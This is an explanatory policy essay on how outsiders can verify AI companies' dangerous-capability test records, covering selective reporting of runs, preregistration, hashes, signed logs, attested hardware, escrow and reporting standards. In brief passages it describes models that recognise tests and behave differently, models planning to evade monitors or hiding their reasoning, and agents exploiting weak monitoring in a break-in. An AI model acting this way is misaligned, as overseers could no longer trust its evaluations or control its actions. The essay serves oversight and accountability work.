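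Published records could make the remaining whistleblowers more effective. An employee who knows the company ran a test on February 3 can see whether it appears in the quarterly release. If it doesn't, the employee can tell the attorney general which record is missing without handing it over. A reporter could check an anonymous claim against the published dates and settings, and the company would find it harder to sustain a vague denial. Sources would also be harder to identify from what they knew, because more people would know the basic facts.

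Evaluation artefacts record what a model did under certain conditions, but not why a manager shortened a test or whether executives understood the result when they approved a launch. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in. That warning would not have appeared in a score, a transcript or a list of settings. An incident log might have shown the weakness, but only after agents had exploited it.

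The records also would not reveal a danger that nobody had thought to test for. A published schedule would show that the company had skipped a required test, but not that a manager had refused to fund an experiment a worried researcher proposed. Outsiders would learn about that only if the researcher told them.

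## Checking that published records are complete and true

A company can publish its test records on time and still mislead readers, sometimes only through haste. The blog post *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes a hypothetical case in which staff plan ten trials just before a launch. Technical faults spoil three of them, everyone else is waiting, and the report gives results from five. Nobody meant to deceive anyone, but readers don't know what happened to the other five.

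| How a record misleads | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The company leaves out some runs | Gaps in the run numbers, or fewer trials than it planned | Register every run before it starts |
| The tested model isn't the one in use | No exact version, or scores that outsiders can't match on the live model | Publish a fingerprint of the tested model and compare it with the live one |
| Testers made little effort to draw out the model's abilities | Another team gets much more out of the same model | Publish the settings, and have outsiders repeat the test with more time and better tools |
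| Someone edited the transcripts | Missing times, or totals that don't match the transcripts | Record each step as it happens, where neither the testers nor the model can alter it |
| The model behaves differently in tests | Its reasoning mentions a test, or it behaves worse in ordinary work | Make tests resemble real work, and compare the results with records of real use |

### How leaving out runs changes the result

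Suppose a company must restrict any model that solves at least 10 of the 50 tasks in a hacking test. Its new model has a true success rate of 22%, so it solves 11 tasks on average and the rule ought to catch it. But models choose their words partly at random, so scores vary. If the tasks are independent, the chance that a run falls below the line is

P(X ≤ 9) = Σ C(50, k) × 0.22^k × 0.78^(50−k), for k from 0 to 9, = 0.313

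where C(50, k) is the number of ways to pick which k tasks the model solves. One honest run therefore misses this model 31.3% of the time.

Now suppose the company runs the test five times and publishes only the lowest score. That score and the transcripts behind it would be real, but the score would be below the threshold of 10 unless all five runs reached it. Each run reaches 10 with probability 0.687, so the chance that at least one falls short is 1 − 0.687^5, or 84.7%. With ten runs, it would be 97.7%.

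Registration removes this advantage because the company publicly commits, before the first run, to a number of runs and a way of combining them. The table shows how several commitments would work for this model and for a weaker one, which has a true success rate of 15% and which the rule should not affect.

| What the company commits to | Chance that the 22% model escapes | Chance that the 15% model is restricted |
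|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it runs five tests and publishes the lowest score | 84.7% | Under 0.1% |
| One run | 31.3% | 20.9% |
| Five runs added together, with the line at 50 of 250 tasks | About 20% | About 2% |
| Five runs, any of which can trigger the restriction | 0.3% | 69% |

Adding the runs together looks best, since it makes both kinds of error less likely than a single run does. The last rule catches nearly every dangerous model but would also restrict many that are safe enough. Under any of these rules, the company must also log runs that crash and the reason for each crash, because otherwise it could call any unwelcome run a technical failure.

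These figures assume that the runs are independent. In practice, a model may solve some tasks every time and others never, so scores vary less by chance between runs. A company can gain more by changing the model or the settings between runs. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that one frontier developer tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the top scorer. In a test for dangerous abilities, a company would have reason to look for a low score instead.

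Secret practice runs don't help a company that relies on luck, because its next registered run still has only a 31.3% chance of falling below the line. But they do help a company find settings under which the model really performs worse. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tested and whether they shared the model and prompt specifications in advance.

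### The wrong version, the easy test and the model that notices

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, asks for a version of each model as close as possible to the one customers will use, with the same tools, settings and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, and it discloses which versions it had for each test.

An easy test can hide both a model's progress and its danger. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a virology test, the same as the earlier o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which helped create the test, required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommended format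 only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI didn't ignore it, but readers of that report couldn't tell that o3 was better than o1 at identifying every correct answer.

Testers also need to say what kind of user they are imitating. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), distinguishes typical users from expert and malicious ones. A low score from a test that imitates a typical user is weak evidence about what a skilled attacker could do.

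No form of record-keeping fixes the problem of a model that detects tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Even a perfect record of those tests would have been misleading. Researchers exposed the cheating by measuring emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with logs of its ordinary work inside the company.

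Reading the model's reasoning can also help. METR reported in late 2025 that monitoring software with access to it was highly effective on hard tasks, largely because models nearly always wrote down their plans for evading the monitor. METR also published MALT, a dataset of behaviours that threaten the integrity of evaluations, which the UK's AI Security Institute has used to test monitors. But this evidence comes from older models. If Axios's sources are right that some unreleased models hide their reasoning entirely, testers can no longer rely on this method.

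### A hash published before the test

A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, which serves as its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same string, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. A company could use this to commit to a test plan without revealing it:

1. It writes down the tasks, settings, number of runs and danger threshold, and adds a long random number so that nobody can guess the plan by hashing likely versions.
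2. It publishes the hash before the test.
3. After the test, it publishes the plan and the random number.
4. Anyone can hash them and compare the result with the string published earlier.

A match proves that the plan existed in exactly this form when the company published the hash, but not that the company followed it. The company could also have published hashes of several plans and revealed only the most convenient one, so a public register should number the hashes, and the company should have to account for each one.

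Hashes are better for checking model files and dates than for making loose comparisons. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that small changes to a text alter its hash even if the meaning stays the same. A hash therefore can't show that two datasets are nearly identical.

A hash can also help outsiders check which model a company is running. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a system in which the company publishes the hash of its model and commits to some of the numbers behind each answer. An auditor posing as an ordinary user sends random queries, and the company must provide mathematical evidence that the promised model answered them. The company would need to store only about one kilobyte per token, even for the largest open-source models. The system would show whether customers were getting the promised model, but not whether staff were using a stronger one.

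### A signed and time-stamped log

A log records what happens after the plan. During each run, software adds entries, each with a digital signature that shows whose system made it and a time stamp from an outside authority. Hashes link the entries, so changing or deleting one breaks the links. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends such a log for AI systems that assess grant applications. Outsiders should regularly save the log's latest hash, because otherwise the company could rebuild the whole log without anyone noticing.

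Such a log proves that nobody has changed an entry since a given time, but the entry may have been false from the start. If the agents in the Hugging Face break-in had written their own entries, a tamper-evident log would have preserved any false ones. The recording software therefore has to run where the agents can't reach it.

### A run inside attested hardware

Some processors can create a sealed area, called an enclave, whose contents even the owner of the computer can't read. This lets a company test a secret model on an assessor's secret tasks without either side seeing the other's material. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure, which goes roughly as follows:

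1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets others recognise the chip's signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the list. This signed list is the attestation.
3. The company and the assessor each compare the hashes with those of the software they expect.
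4. Each uploads its material in encrypted form, and both approve the code before it runs.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

An attestation can also cover the test itself. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an enclave that signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, test code and data to the result, and publishes it in a public log. Customers could later check that the model answering them is the one that was tested. But a company could run five attested tests and publish only one, so this method still needs registration. It also can't show that the test was good.

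Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was slow and expensive. It processed about 1.8 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. It also needed a compressed version of the model, which scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. An audit of a compressed model could therefore understate what the full model can do.

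Newer chips have largely solved the speed problem for small models. In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on a modern Nvidia chip, using hardware that adds less than 5% to the computing work. They tested it on tasks from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, encrypted the tasks and graded the answers. Agreeing contracts and reviewing code now take the most time, though models with trillions of parameters would need clusters of many machines.

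The design assumes that the chip maker and the cloud provider won't conspire against a user. In this pilot, Google owned the model, provided the cloud and supplied the services that signed and verified the attestation. AVERI agreed to go ahead even though it couldn't inspect some of Google's code. The pilot is good evidence that the method works between parties that mostly trust each other, but much weaker evidence that an assessor could catch a company determined to cheat.

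### Later release from escrow

Some material is too dangerous or valuable to publish immediately. A company could instead deposit the model, the tasks and the full transcripts with an independent custodian, publish their hashes, and set the conditions for release in advance. For example, the custodian might release a model once public models had overtaken it on every risk the company tracks.

Once the files are released, anyone could check them against the hashes and repeat the test. A match would prove that the company had committed to these files, though the original transcripts could still have been incomplete. To reproduce the answers exactly, testers would also need the original software and the random values it used. The prospect of this check gives a company a reason to be honest now, but the check may come years after the model could have done harm. Until then, the custodian has to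 guard a file that people would want to steal.

### Standards for what to report

These methods protect records without determining what the records should contain. Three voluntary standards address that.

| | STREAM | Evaluation Cards | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Company reports on chemical and biological tests | Published results of AI tests in general | How outside evaluators work |
| Main fields | The threat, the test and its grading, how testers drew out abilities, performance, comparison with people, and interpretation | Design, steps before the run, the run itself, later use and upkeep, and publication | Access and resources, conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, open methods, and limits on redaction |
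| Treatment of secrets | A third party sees sensitive details and confirms them | Missing fields are visible to readers | Evaluators say whether redactions affect the conclusions |

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and set out 28 reporting criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. A report should give the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and the results that would rule a danger in or out. It should also say what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong, and whether the company registered this in advance. STREAM judges only the reporting, so a company could meet every criterion with a weak test.

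Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025. They counted how many of the applicable criteria each company at least partly met on its best-documented test:

- 11 of 20 for OpenAI's o3
- 11 of 23 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4
- 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro

All three reports missed the same seven criteria. None gave an example question or full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities. The omissions could matter a great deal. Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google's results and found that Gemini had beaten experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. All three assessors had helped write STREAM, but they invited the companies to dispute their judgements. The companies had published their reports before STREAM existed, so the reports' STREAM scores are a baseline, not evidence that anyone broke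 a promise.

Evaluation Cards cover far more results in less depth. In June 2026, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, applied them to about 102,000 published results from 5,816 models. Each card shows whether someone could repeat a test, how fully its makers documented it, who reported the result, and whether it can be compared with others. The main findings were poor:

- 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.
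- On 180 pairs of model and test that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings. Outsiders supplied 16.6%.
- Only one party had reported 98.2% of the pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.
- No test had a link to a plan registered in advance.

Most of these results come from ordinary benchmarks rather than tests for dangerous abilities, and the collection relies on automated tools that may have missed settings published elsewhere. Even so, the disagreement between organisations is a strong reason for more than one to run any test whose result could lead to restrictions on a model. The framework behind the cards includes registration and test awareness, but Reuel and colleagues leave commitments made before a run to separate registers.

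AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations. According to Charnock and colleagues, it sets "minimum operating conditions", including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing. SecureBio, which helped write it, won't accept funding that depends on its findings or let a developer redact unfavourable ones. SecureBio goes beyond the standard by keeping some tasks entirely private. If a model does much better on the shared tasks than on the private ones, its developer may have trained it on the shared tasks. There seems to be no count of compliance with AEF-1 like the one for STREAM, and the information about SecureBio's practices comes from its own description rather than an audit.

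### Tests that never reach the log

All these methods check records that somebody chose to enter. Suppose the company in the hacking example secretly tries a dozen settings, finds one under which the model does badly, and registers a single run with that setting. The hash matches, the signatures are valid and the hardware attests to the result. The published record doesn't show the dozen earlier tests, but the engineer who ran them knows about them.

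An embedded assessor might find them too. Every test uses computing time, so the assessor can compare the company's records of computing jobs with its register of tests and ask about any that don't match. A test with 50 tasks is easy to lose among thousands of other jobs, however. An employee who supplies a date and the name of a team makes the search far easier. (If the company's public account of its testing was materially false, California law may protect that employee.)

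Charnock and colleagues report that METR, during its work at Anthropic, found a bug that left calls to subagents (helpers that an AI agent starts) unmonitored. The monitoring records could have been accurate and still have omitted everything the subagents did, so the records alone would not have revealed the gap. Anthropic fixed the bug less than 24 hours after METR identified it.

Employees and assessors make mistakes as well. An engineer may believe that managers hid a run that had crashed after two tasks. If the company registers every run and logs every crash, an assessor can settle the question by finding the entry and checking the time, without deciding whom to believe.
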